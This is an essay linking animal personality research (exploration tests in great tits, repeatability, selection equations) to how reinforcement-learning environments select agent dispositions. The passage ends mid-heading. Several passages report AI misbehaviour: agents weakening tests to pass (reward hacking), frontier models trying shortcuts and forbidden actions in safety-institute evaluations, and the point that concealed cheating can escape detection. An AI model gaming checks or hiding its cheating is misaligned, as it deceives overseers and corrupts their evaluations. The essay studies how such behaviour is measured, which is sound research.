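# How Training Environments Select for Agent Dispositions: Lessons from Animal Personality Research

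## What animal personality is, and why it bears on trained agents

Biologists have a standard test of how readily a great tit, a common European woodland songbird, explores. *Epigenetics of Animal Personality* (2020), by van Oers, Sepers and colleagues, describes one version. Researchers at the Netherlands Institute of Ecology took ten-day-old nestlings from wild nests and raised them by hand. A month or two after hatching, each bird entered an unfamiliar room, two meters by four, with five artificial trees. A bird that visited four trees within a minute scored 10, and a bird that had reached no more than three after ten minutes scored 0. The researchers also put two strange objects, a Pink Panther model and a penlight battery, in the bird's home cage. They gave up to five points for each object, and a bird that pecked the object got all five.

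Researchers use a quicker test for wild birds. In *Personality and Information Gathering in Free-Ranging Great Tits*, they caught birds, housed them overnight, and the next morning counted their flights between trees and hops between branches for two minutes. Scores from the two tests can't be converted into each other, so a bird's score is meaningful only in comparison with those of other birds that took the same test.

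A single exploration score is weak evidence of personality, because a bird might rush about because it is restless that morning, or sit still because the journey to the laboratory frightened it. Biologists speak of personality only when the differences between birds last. *Sex‐specific responses to territorial intrusions in a communication network*, which describes field experiments on great tits, reports that the species' exploration scores are repeatable and predict behavior in many other contexts. The differences are also partly heritable. In the breeding experiment that supplied van Oers and colleagues with their birds, fast explorers were paired with fast and slow with slow for four generations, and the heritable share of the variation was estimated at 54 percent.

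### Consistency and the five usual axes

Animal personality means differences in behavior between individuals that stay consistent over time and across situations. Réale, Reader and colleagues (2007) explain in *Integrating animal temperament within ecology and evolution* that an animal may grow bolder with age or more timid in a dangerous place and still count as consistent, so long as the differences between individuals largely remain. Personality in this sense is a property of a group, because one bird's score alone doesn't show whether that bird is fast or slow. Temporary states such as hunger don't count as personality, nor do quirks peculiar to one animal, such as a cat's taste for corn.

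Réale and colleagues sorted the traits onto five axes:

- **Boldness** is readiness to act when the action carries a risk of harm or loss, as when a predator is near.
- **Exploration** is how readily an individual investigates new places or objects.
- **Activity** is its general level of movement, which is best measured where nothing is new or dangerous.
- **Aggressiveness** is readiness to harm, exclude or threaten a rival.
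- **Sociability** is the tendency to seek company or avoid it, fighting aside.

Each axis is a continuum, such as the one from "bold" to "shy", and an individual's behavioral type is its place along that continuum. Réale and colleagues offered the list as a working tool, but most of the field has settled on it. The overwhelming majority of studies measure these five traits, according to *Broader horizons for animal personality research*, a paper on whether there might be others.

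Boldness and exploration are hard to tell apart. A new object may also be dangerous, and a bird shut in a strange room cannot opt out of the test. Critics cited by Réale and colleagues have argued that movement under those conditions may reflect general activity or fear more than exploration. Biologists also do not always find lasting differences between individuals. *Individual exploratory responses are not repeatable across time or context* reports tests of four food-storing species of the crow family with much the same equipment, two unfamiliar rooms with five artificial trees in each. Repeatability, the share of all variation in a behavior that lies between individuals, therefore has to be measured separately for each species and each test. Similarly, a single trial in which a model acts rashly is not enough to show that it has a rash disposition.

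Some researchers object to the word "personality". Biologists have applied it to animals as simple as sea anemones, some of which differ consistently in how they respond when startled. The article *Which animals have personality* rejects this use. It argues that consistency is not enough, since eye color and running speed are also stable and biology can explain both. In its view, the term is justified only when behavior is complex enough that a psychological term such as "extraversion" explains it more efficiently than biology does, and when there are grounds for inferring other accompanying processes, such as emotion or attention. Réale and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately left inner states out of their definitions, partly because ecologists distrust such inferences.

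For software, it is safer to define a disposition more narrowly, in terms of behavior, as a tendency to act in a certain way that recurs across times and situations and differs between individuals or models. Researchers can establish that a model has such a tendency without taking a view on whether it feels anything.

### How reinforcement learning changes behavior

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In modern systems, this rule is stored in the weights, the adjustable numbers of a neural network. A *reward* is the number that determines which actions training makes more likely. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, after which the environment resets. An *update* is the change that training makes to the weights based on the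 rewards.

Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, give the usual statement of the goal, which is to find the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in situation sₜ at step t, and E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula has no term for caution or curiosity. An agent ends up with such tendencies only to the extent that they raise the sum, or because training happens to leave them in place.

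Language models that act as agents train in richer settings. In a coding task, for example, the environment contains a description of a bug, a copy of the project's files, tools such as a text editor and a command line, a step limit, and a set of tests that runs at the end. The model reads files, edits them, runs commands and eventually stops. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The environment then resets the files, and the model tries again.

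In one common training scheme, the model attempts the same task several times, and the update compares the attempts' rewards. Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and two of eight attempts pass, earning a reward of 1 each, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and each failing one is 0.25 below it. The update raises the probability of the actions in the passing attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failing ones, in proportion to these gaps. It does this for every action in an attempt, whether or not the action helped fix the bug. If both passing attempts also overwrote a settings file without reading it first, the model becomes more likely to do that too.

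Much of this averages out over thousands of tasks. A habit unrelated to passing appears in failures about as often as its frequency predicts, so the pushes toward and away from it roughly cancel. The habits that remain are those that tend to accompany a pass, whether or not anyone wanted them. If checking files uses up steps and the step limit is tight, haste accompanies passing. If the model can reach the tests and weaken them, tampering does too. Such tampering is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend.

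A simpler model shows how much the setting alone can determine which disposition does best. In *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, the biologists Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) use reinforcement learners as stand-ins for foraging animals. Their forager starts at one end of a line of sites, on a reward worth 1 per step. At the far end, *d* steps away, is a reward worth *R*, which the forager does not know about. At each step, the forager heads for the best reward found so far with probability 1 − ε and moves at random with probability ε. Exploration here means trying actions whose value is still uncertain, and ε is the forager's fixed tendency to explore.

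When *R* is 2.5 and the distance is 10, the best ε is zero, because the time lost in traveling outweighs the gain. If *R* doubles to 5, or the distance halves, some exploration is better than none. Wolfe and Plotkin treat ε as something natural selection might set, because an animal may be unable to adjust its exploration rate from moment to moment. Learning in their model changes only the forager's estimates of what each site is worth, not ε. In a language-model agent, the readiness to explore is encoded in the same weights that training updates, so it is reasonable to expect the training tasks to change it. Wolfe and Plotkin's model does not test this inference.

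For anyone who trains agents, this raises the questions of which dispositions training environments reward by accident, and whether variety in those environments preserves behavioral variation or erases it.

### Where the comparison fits and where it strains

Evidence from animals can help with these questions only as far as the parts of one process match the parts of the other.

| In animals | In reinforcement learning | How well they match |
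|---|---|---|
| Habitat | The set of tasks, with its tools and rules | Well. Both determine which actions are possible and which pay. |
| Predator | Penalty | Partly. A predator can end a life, while a penalty subtracts a number that a designer chose. |
| Survival and breeding | Reward | Partly. Both make some behavior more common, but an agent that fails simply starts again. |
| Population | The actions, attempts or training runs under comparison | **Weakest.** Training usually produces one policy, where a population has many individuals. |

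Han and colleagues tested the predator row directly. Eight thirsty mice crossed a hexagonal arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot hunted them and fired a puff of air at any mouse it caught. In a simulated copy of the arena, a reinforcement learning agent received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a puff. The mice and the agent succeeded at similar rates, in 86 percent and about 80 percent of runs respectively, but behaved very differently. About 70 percent of the mice's paths hugged the walls, while none of the agent's did. The mice visited 77 percent of the arena and often waited near the entrance, while the agent covered 21.3 percent and went more or less straight to the goal.

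Han and colleagues describe the agent as lacking an instinct for self-preservation. A simpler reading is that the agent was responding to a penalty of one point per puff, whereas the mice responded to the same mild stimulus with evolved caution. When the researchers multiplied the negative rewards by 200 during training, the agent took more varied routes and kept closer to the walls, which supports this reading. However, it still did not wait at the entrance the way mice do.

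Training is a kind of selection in the broad sense, meaning any process by which a trait becomes more or less common because of its consequences.

The population row is harder to repair. Personality consists of differences between individuals, such as the birds in a wood. A single policy that explores on some attempts and holds back on others resembles one bird whose behavior changes from day to day, rather than a mixed population of fast and slow explorers. Biologists subtract that day-to-day variation before they speak of personality. The nearest counterpart to a population is a set of models from separate training runs, which developers seldom study for its own sake.

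In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) trained eight artificial fish, four orange and four blue, with each color group in its own virtual tank. All eight had the same network design and the same learning algorithm, which rewarded them only for encountering things they could not predict. The researchers then froze the weights and gave each fish 1,000 trials in which it could swim near a shoal of the familiar color or one of the other color. The fish spent an average of 86 percent of their time with the familiar color, but five spent more than 90 percent and the other three between 55 and 63 percent. McGraw and colleagues call these "personality differences" and trace them to the only things that varied, the random starting weights and each fish's own experience in the tank.

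The sample is small, and the researchers looked for individual differences only within each task, whereas biologists also ask for consistency across contexts. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that the same training always produces the same disposition. None of the fish had a reward that favored one way of behaving, so the result doesn't show whether the split would have persisted under such a reward.

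### Who has joined the two fields

Few people have tried to connect animal personality research to AI. Gunnar De Winter's essay *AI personalities* (2018) drew parallels between animal personality and the effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. De Winter argued that people who worry about the effects of such a system had neglected the possibility that it would have a personality. Two years later, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (2020) connected reinforcement learning to ecology through the study of how changing environments shaped human evolution. They wanted agents with open-ended skills and were not much concerned with individual differences, but they drew on the idea that a constant environment may favor innate behavior, while a changing one may favor plasticity, the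 ability of an individual to change its behavior with circumstances. If that carries over to training, varied tasks might produce a single flexible agent even when the developer hoped for several distinct ones.

The fullest case for studying individual differences in reinforcement learning is *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026). Researchers commonly train the same system several times from different random starting points and report the best run or the average. Govoni and colleagues object that this throws away the distribution of behavior, which is what a biologist would want to see. In their view, behavioral ecology once made the same mistake by treating differences between animals as noise around an optimum.

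They also prefer to let differences arise from ordinary learning rather than reward agents for being different, as some existing methods do. They describe one such mechanism, the "hot stove effect", in which an agent that gets a bad result the first time it tries an option avoids that option and so never finds out that the result was a fluke. Two identical learners with different first experiences can therefore develop lasting differences in behavior. In simulations by some of the same researchers, evolutionary algorithms, which breed from a population of candidate policies, produced a range of strategies that performed equally well. They write that no one has tested whether this range would remain if each agent learned by individual reinforcement learning.

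The paper proposes a research program for building better models of animals and reports no new experiment. The complaint about averages also applies to agents built for practical use. A developer who saw only the arena success rates, 86 percent and about 80, would have no reason to suspect that one of the two agents had been running past the predator.

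## Measuring dispositions in animals and in AI agents

To separate lasting differences between animals from passing ones, biologists test each animal several times and split the variation in the scores into two parts. The between-individual variance reflects how far apart the animals' own averages lie. The within-individual variance reflects how much each animal's scores scatter around its own average. Repeatability, R, is the between-individual share of the total:

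R = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

*Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others*, a study of wild crickets, reports a between-individual variance of 0.30 and a within-individual variance of 0.90 for shyness in the laboratory. Repeatability was therefore R = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.90) = 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the variation was between crickets and the rest came from the same cricket scoring differently from one test to the next.

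R is also the expected correlation between two tests of the same animals, so a single test of a cricket's shyness predicts the next one poorly. The mean of n tests is more reliable, with a repeatability of nR / (1 + (n − 1)R), which reaches 0.75 for these crickets after nine tests.

Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009), in *The repeatability of behaviour*, pooled 759 estimates of repeatability from 114 studies and found an average of 0.37. Mate preferences were among the most studied behaviors and among the least repeatable. Repeatability was higher in the field than in the laboratory, and higher when less time passed between tests. The effect of time can be large. In *Personality in juvenile Atlantic cod ecotypes and implications for fisheries management*, the distance young cod swam in an open-field test had a repeatability of 0.80 over a short interval in January, but only 0.36 in one comparison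 over a longer interval.

Because repeatability is a ratio, two very different populations can have the same value. Suppose the between- and within-individual variances are 1 and 3 in one population, and 4 and 12 in another that took the same test. R is 0.25 in both, but in standard deviations, the animals in the second population differ from each other twice as much, and each animal's own behavior varies twice as much. If the within-individual variance in the first population then fell from 3 to 1, R would double to 0.5, even though the differences between animals had not changed.

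Hertel, Niemelä and colleagues (2020), in *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data*, advise against using repeatability to judge which of two groups varies more between individuals, because repeatability also rises when each individual behaves more consistently. They recommend comparing the between-individual variance, scaled by the trait's average. The same problem would arise with trained agents. If a new training method raised the repeatability of caution across a set of models, the models might differ more from one another, or each might have become more consistent.

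### Tests that share the name "boldness"

High repeatability shows that a test measures something lasting, but not what it measures. White, Meekan and colleagues (2013) compared several common tests of boldness in *A Comparison of Measures of Boldness and Their Relationships to Survival*. They caught 92 lemon damselfish that were about to settle on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, and released each one beside its own small patch of coral. Divers timed how long each fish took to reach the coral. After it had settled in, they watched it for three minutes, recording how often it fed and how far it strayed from shelter. They also placed a few Lego blocks near it, and thrust a pencil toward it to see how far it fled and how soon it came back.

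After correction for the number of comparisons, only two correlations between the behaviors were significant. Fish that fed more also ventured farther from shelter (r = 0.61) and returned sooner after the pencil thrust (r = −0.35). White and colleagues concluded that the measures were not interchangeable. Only one of the twelve measures, the distance a fish ventured from shelter, predicted whether it survived the next two days, so a researcher who had used only the Lego blocks would have found no link between boldness and survival.

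The tests were somewhat related, however. A statistical model with a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the pattern of covariation. Each fish also took each test only once, because damselfish learn to recognize a threat after one exposure. Single trials are noisy, which weakens correlations. Even two tests that measured exactly the same trait would correlate at only about 0.37 if each had a repeatability of 0.37. Noise may therefore explain some of the disagreement between the tests, though White and colleagues cite earlier work in which fish behavior was considerably more stable than a repeatability of 0.37 implies.

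The tests agree better in some other species. Four measures of boldness correlated strongly in male two-spotted gobies, according to *Context Consistency and Seasonal Variation in Boldness of Male Two-Spotted Gobies*. In farmed mink, however, *Context Matters* attributes apparent boldness to sociability in tests with other mink, and to fearfulness and coping style, which were uncorrelated with each other, in tests without other mink.

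Researchers should check in each species whether a test measures the trait it is meant to measure. *Chiroptera Personality*, a guide to personality research on bats, describes one such check. Bats that left a refuge quickly were also bold about feeding after a simulated attack, so the two tests gave consistent results. How quickly bats left the refuge was unrelated to their general activity, so the test was not just measuring restlessness.

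Boldness in an AI agent would need the same treatment. An agent might delete files without a backup, guess at a missing requirement, or spend a user's money without asking. All three are risky, but a model that does one will not necessarily do the others.

### The retracted spider studies

Some of the best-known evidence on animal personality turned out to be unreliable for a different reason. Jonathan Pruitt, a behavioral ecologist, published many papers on spider personality during the 2010s. In January 2020 Kate Laskowski, who co-wrote the 2009 meta-analysis, announced that she no longer trusted data Pruitt had supplied for papers they had written together. The data recorded how long spiders stayed still after a puff of air, a common test of boldness. Different spiders had identical times far more often than chance would produce.

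Journals retracted three of the joint papers, and later retractions brought the total to more than a dozen. In 2023 McMaster University in Canada, where Pruitt had held a research chair, announced that its investigation had found fabricated and falsified data.

The three papers were about how personality develops in social spiders. They reported that spiders living with the same companions for longer came to differ more consistently from one another, and that groups did worse when researchers kept changing their members. Stable company may have these effects, but those experiments no longer count as evidence for them. The average repeatability of 0.37 is more reliable, because Bell and colleagues published it years before the three papers appeared, and it draws on too many studies for any one laboratory's data to change it much. Other findings that depend on Pruitt's data need to be checked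 one by one against the journals' notices.

### What 80 models do in recorded runs

The nearest equivalent of this work for AI agents is *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers examined records of what large language models had done as agents, looking for lasting differences between the models. Each record, or trajectory, contains the messages, tool calls and results from one attempt at a task. The researchers collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks, covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step.

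They analyzed 27,803 trajectories, far fewer than they collected. They first removed unsuitable runs, such as those with too few steps, and then kept at most 30 for each combination of model, task and harness.

Another language model labeled each step with the kinds of behavior it contained, such as planning, reasoning or retrieving information. The researchers used these labels to compute 211 features of how each agent worked, including how often it planned and what it tended to do next. A word-counting program added 107 features of how it wrote, for a total of 318. The researchers then subtracted the average effect of each task and harness, so that a model would not look cautious just because it had run in a setup that encouraged caution.

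Each feature had to pass three filters:

- **Stability.** When the researchers split a model's runs on one kind of task into two random halves, the halves had to give similar averages. This left 179 features.
- **Consistency.** Models that scored high on one kind of task had to tend to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. This left 118.
- **Discriminability.** At least a tenth of the remaining variation had to lie between models. This left 79.

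The last filter uses the intra-class correlation, which is repeatability under another name:

ICC = V_model / (V_model + V_within)

Models take the place of animals, and runs take the place of repeated tests. The threshold of 0.10 is low, because a feature could pass even if 90 percent of its variation came from differences between runs of the same model. Only four of the 79 features that passed reach the animal average of 0.37, and all four concern word choice, such as how often a model writes "we". Among features that describe how agents work, the highest value is 0.36, and the share of behavior labeled as planning has a value of 0.24.

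These figures don't show that models have weaker dispositions than animals. Biologists usually repeat the same test, while these runs covered many different problems, which adds variation within each model. When the ICC is low, a single run is weak evidence about a model, but an average over many runs is more reliable. By the formula for averages, a feature with an ICC of 0.10 reaches a repeatability of 0.77 over 30 runs.

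Zhao and colleagues then grouped the 79 features into six factors, each a set of features that rise and fall together across models.

| Factor | What raises a model's score | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Stating the next step at almost every turn | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o3 |
| Deliberate | Analyzing each result before acting on it | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
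| Talkative | Writing full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Responsible | Using words such as "we", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Energetic | Narrating its own checks, with words such as "Great" | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Using words such as "never", "all" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most models score near the average |

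The names are broader than what the factors measure. A model scores high on "responsible" by using polite, collaborative wording, whether or not it acts responsibly. None of the six factors corresponds to boldness, exploration or aggressiveness, and only the planful and deliberate factors describe how an agent works. But those two were very stable, reappearing each time the researchers left out one of the 12 kinds of task and repeated the whole analysis.

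The labels behind them are less reliable. When a person labeled 56 of the same steps, agreement with the labeling model was weak, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on planning was 0.22, and the model found planning in twice as many steps as the person did. The factor also counts only plans that an agent writes down.

### Why newer models look more planful

Newer models scored higher on the planful factor (r = 0.42 with release date), which was also the only factor that rose with task success (r = 0.38). Zhao and colleagues suggest that agentic training, in which a model practices long tasks with tools, may be responsible. That would fit the way reinforcement learning strengthens whatever habits tend to accompany success.

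The study can't show that this happened, because it compared finished models and did not vary their training. Newer models also differ from older ones in size, training text and the instructions their developers gave them. Almost every OpenAI model scored below average on the planful factor, so a change in OpenAI's share of the models from year to year could produce a trend by itself. A direct test would compare one model before and after agentic training, with everything else held fixed. Such a test could use intermediate versions of models like those Zhao and colleagues had set aside in their collection.

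### Habits on everyday tasks

Public benchmarks mostly reward correct answers, but *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that an agent can reasonably handle in several ways. Asked how to limit a child's tablet use, for example, one agent may ask which device the child has, while another gives instructions for several. The researchers ran 18 models three times on each of 86 tasks, for a total of 4,644 runs. Another language model played the user, and a separate one classified each run on 23 axes, such as when the agent asks questions and how it handles conflicting requirements from the user.

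Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often filled in missing information without telling the user. To test whether such habits carried over between tasks, Song and colleagues profiled each model on half the tasks and looked for the closest match among profiles built from the other half. The match was the same model about 90 percent of the time and always came from the same family. This is good evidence of consistency across situations, but it measures how recognizable a model is, not the share of variation that lies between models.

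The habits were also hard to change. When Song and colleagues instructed a Gemma model to adopt the behavior it showed least often on each axis, the average frequency of that behavior rose only from 3.6 to 23.0 percent. The model readily used more decorative symbols, but an instruction to cite sources throughout its answers had little effect. Training a smaller Gemma model on runs by Claude Opus 5 barely moved its profile toward Claude's. How far reinforcement learning could shift the same habits remains open, because this training taught the model to imitate or prefer another model's runs and did not reward it for its own results.

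*AI Behavioral Science* (2026) points out that a company can change a commercial model between tests without telling anyone. A biologist retesting a marked bird does not have this problem. The paper recommends recording the exact version and date, repeating the same tests over time, and varying the wording of each prompt, since small changes in wording can alter the result. It also recommends reporting the full range of a model's responses, because any single response is only one of many the model could have given.

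### Asking a model about itself

A questionnaire would take much less work than recording thousands of runs. Zhao and colleagues gave their models a standard human personality test and compared the results with the six factors. Extraversion, the closest counterpart to the energetic factor, had almost no correlation with it (r = 0.07). Agreeableness had a slight negative correlation with the responsible factor, and no correlation between a trait and a factor remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behavior at about 0.30.

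Part of the gap may come from comparing measures of different things. A questionnaire item about enjoying company, for example, may not measure the same trait as a count of how often a model writes "Great." Song and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models directly about the 23 habits they had observed. A model's answer matched its most common behavior on 50.9 percent of the axes, against 33.3 percent for random guessing. Models' descriptions of themselves are therefore somewhat informative when the question is specific, but they are wrong about half the time.

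### Measuring how often models cheat

Cheating matters more for safety than most of these habits. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find hidden strings by a set route and within clear rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in those tests tried shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1 percent.

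When a behavior is recorded only as present or absent, repeatability can be low even if models differ greatly. If half the models in a group cheat in 10 percent of runs and the other half in 50 percent, and each run is scored 1 for cheating and 0 otherwise, the between-model variance is 0.04 and the within-model variance is 0.17, so R = 0.04 / 0.21 = 0.19. That is about half the animal average, even though half the models cheat five times as often as the rest. A single rate per model also does not show whether the same models cheat most on every kind of task. If the order changed between tasks, the rates would depend heavily on which tasks the testers had chosen.

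Measurements also depend on the detection method. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its counts of cheating show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. An agent that hides its cheating well could therefore score better than one that cheats less often but openly.

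## How rewards and survival change a disposition

Natural selection changes a disposition only when three conditions hold (van Oers, 2003, *On the Genetics of Avian Personalities*, citing the biologist John Endler). Individuals must differ in the trait, those differences must go with consistent differences in fitness (an individual's contribution of offspring to later generations), and offspring must resemble their parents in the trait. If a hard winter kills the bold birds in a wood but boldness does not run in families, the survivors' chicks will be as bold as earlier broods.

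### Breeding fast and slow explorers

The breeder's equation predicts how far a trait will move in one generation:

R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, the gap between the average of the individuals that become parents and the average of the whole population. R is the response, the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the share of all variation in the trait that comes from additive genetic differences, the kind that parents pass on reliably. If the birds in a wood score 6 on average, the parents of the next generation score 10, and h² is 0.5, then S is 4, R is 2, and the chicks should average 8. Heritability is usually lower than repeatability, because how birds grew up can also cause lifelong differences between them.

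Researchers can rearrange the equation to estimate heritability, dividing the response by the differential. The 54 percent estimate for great tits comes from this kind of calculation. The founding birds averaged 6.45 on a scale from 0 to 20 that combined scores from the tests with the unfamiliar room and the two strange objects. The researchers bred the fast and slow lines from these birds, starting with nine pairs in each.

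| Line | Sum of selection differentials | Average after four generations | Total response | Response divided by differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | +10.95 | 15.00 | +8.55 | 0.78 |
| Slow | −9.61 | 2.31 | −4.14 | 0.43 |

Across all generations of both lines, the slope of the response against the selection differential, which estimates heritability, was 0.545, with a standard error of 0.046. A single generation would have given an unreliable estimate. The first parents of the slow line scored 6.26 below average but their chicks only 0.62 below, which implies a heritability of 0.10. The fast line's estimate in the same year was 1.00. The slow line may have changed less overall because no bird can score below 0.

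Parents pass on more than genes, so the researchers had to rule out upbringing. They moved the eggs to foster mothers in the wild and, a day after hatching, mixed chicks from the two lines in the same nests. The chicks' later scores followed those of their biological parents, and the foster parents had no detectable effect. Something in the egg, such as hormones from the mother, could still have affected the scores, though van Oers considers this unlikely.

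Heritability was lower outside the breeding lines. The researchers caught 15 wild pairs and their 102 nestlings, tested the parents, raised the young by hand and compared the scores. The resemblance implied a heritability of 0.25 or 0.33, depending on whether larger families counted for more. Standard rearing removes much of the variation that weather, food and rivals would otherwise cause, so genes account for a larger share of what remains. The parents and young in this comparison were also tested at very different ages. With a selection differential of 4, lowering heritability from 0.545 to 0.3 reduces the predicted shift from 2.2 points to 1.2.

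### Two ways for an average to change

The breeder's equation applies to traits that parents pass to offspring. A more general formula, which George Price published in the 1970s, makes no assumption about how a trait is passed on. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that it covers learning and culture as well as genetics. In the form that *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* uses, it reads

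Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's trait value, such as its exploration score, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average. The relative fitness w is an individual's number of offspring divided by the average number. Cov(w, z), the selection term, is the covariance between fitness and the trait, and it is positive when individuals with high trait values leave more offspring. Δz is the difference in trait value between an individual and its offspring, and E(w Δz), the transmission term, is the average of that difference weighted by each parent's fitness.

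Suppose three birds score 4, 10 and 16 and leave one, two and three chicks. Their average score is 10 and their relative fitnesses are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which makes the selection term 2. If every chick matched its parent, the next generation would average 12. If every chick instead scored halfway between its parent and 10, the six chicks would score 7, 10, 10, 13, 13 and 13, for an average of 11. The transmission term is −1, and the total change is 2 − 1 = 1. The breeder's equation gives the same answer with S = 2 and h² = 0.5.

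*The 'algebra of evolution'* explains that an average can change because the mix of individuals changes or because the individuals' own values do. If every bird in a wood grew bolder after a mild winter and none died or bred, the formula's selection term would be zero and the transmission term would account for the whole change. The distinction matters for AI because it is not obvious which term describes training.

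### The same arithmetic in reinforcement learning

A policy that takes a bold action 10 percent of the time can be treated mathematically as a population in which 10 percent of the members always take it. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this equivalence to earlier work by Bloembergen and colleagues. Researchers can use it to study how the share of members taking an action grows when that action earns more reward than the others.

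Suppose an agent in one particular situation chooses among several actions. Each action a has an adjustable number x(a), its logit, and the policy converts logits into probabilities by the softmax rule:

p(a) = exp(x(a)) / Σ exp(x(b))

If action a has average reward r(a), the policy's average reward is r̄ = Σ p(b) r(b), where the sum runs over all actions b.

A small increase in x(a) raises p(a) at the rate p(a)(1 − p(a)) and lowers the probability of every other action b at the rate p(a)p(b). Multiplying each of these changes by the reward for that action, and adding up the results, gives the effect on the average reward, which simplifies to p(a)[r(a) − r̄]. Ordinary gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its effect:

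dx(a)/dt = p(a) [r(a) − r̄]

As in the earlier bug-fixing example, the change in an action's logit depends on how far its reward is above or below the average. A reward of 0.6 raises the logit when the average is 0.5 and lowers it when the average is 0.7.

The ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how far the logits move. A variant, the *natural* policy gradient, measures it by how much the action probabilities change. This cancels the factor p(a) in the logit's movement, and the probabilities then follow

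dp(a)/dt = p(a) [r(a) − r̄]

This is exactly the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which p(a) is the share of a population that belongs to type a and r(a) is that type's fitness. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation. Some other learning rules approach the same equation as their steps become very small, a result that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits to Börgers and Sarin. A biologist reads the equation as some types outbreeding others, while a machine learning researcher reads it as a sequence of small updates.

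The ordinary softmax gradient does not give the replicator equation. Under it, the probabilities follow

dp(a)/dt = p(a) ( p(a)[r(a) − r̄] − Σ p(b)² [r(b) − r̄] )

Each action's advantage over the average is now multiplied by an extra factor, the action's probability. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that an action that has become rare is therefore very slow to recover. An agent that seldom tries an action has few chances to reinforce it, and the ordinary gradient doesn't compensate for that.

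### A bold action that starts at 10 percent

Suppose an agent can act boldly for an average reward of 0.6 or cautiously for 0.5, and starts out acting boldly 10 percent of the time. Its average reward is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. The bold action's reward is 0.09 above that average, and the cautious action's is 0.01 below it.

Under the natural gradient, the probability of the bold action initially grows at 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 per unit of training time. Under the ordinary gradient it grows at 0.0016, less than a fifth as fast. Solving the two equations gives the time the bold action needs to reach 50 percent:

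| Starting probability of the bold action | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 22 units | 66 units |
| 1 percent | 46 units | 541 units |

A larger step size would speed up either method, so the comparison between columns means little by itself, and the comparison within each column is more informative. When the bold action starts ten times rarer, the natural gradient takes about twice as long and the ordinary gradient about eight times as long. Boldness eventually takes over in both cases, although its reward is only a tenth of a point higher and nobody set out to train it. An action that starts with a probability of exactly zero never appears.

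The extra factor also means that the order of an agent's experiences can matter. Suppose an agent is equally likely to respond to an unclear instruction by guessing, asking or giving up. It first trains under the ordinary gradient on tasks that give a reward of 1 for guessing and 0 for anything else, until it guesses 80 percent of the time. It then trains for just as long on tasks that reward only asking. Afterwards it still guesses 51 percent of the time and asks only 36 percent of the time. Under the natural gradient, guessing and asking would end up equally likely, because each logit grows by the total reward offered for its response.

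Hennes and colleagues found a similar lag in a coin-matching game. The opponent played heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner also had a third option, which always lost. The ordinary gradient adapted so slowly after the switch that its shortfall against always playing tails grew in proportion to the game's length. The shortfall of Hedge, a step-by-step relative of the replicator equation, stayed constant.

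These results are exact only for a single situation with a separate logit for each action, small steps and accurate average rewards. In a neural network the actions share weights, so reinforcing one disposition can shift another. In a common training scheme, a model attempts a task several times and its scores are compared. This scheme usually adds a further step, dividing each score's difference from the average by the spread of the scores. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze the scheme with two types of answer, good and bad, and again find a replicator-like equation with the extra slowing factor.

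Experiments by Rad and colleagues also show that "fitness" in training is whatever the grader records. They trained a small language model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted some of the rewards. The model improved as long as good programs passed more often than bad ones, though more noise slowed the improvement. When bad programs passed more often, the model got steadily worse. A grader that consistently scores hasty work slightly higher would probably select for haste in the same way, though the experiments tested correctness, not dispositions.

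### The behavioral selection model

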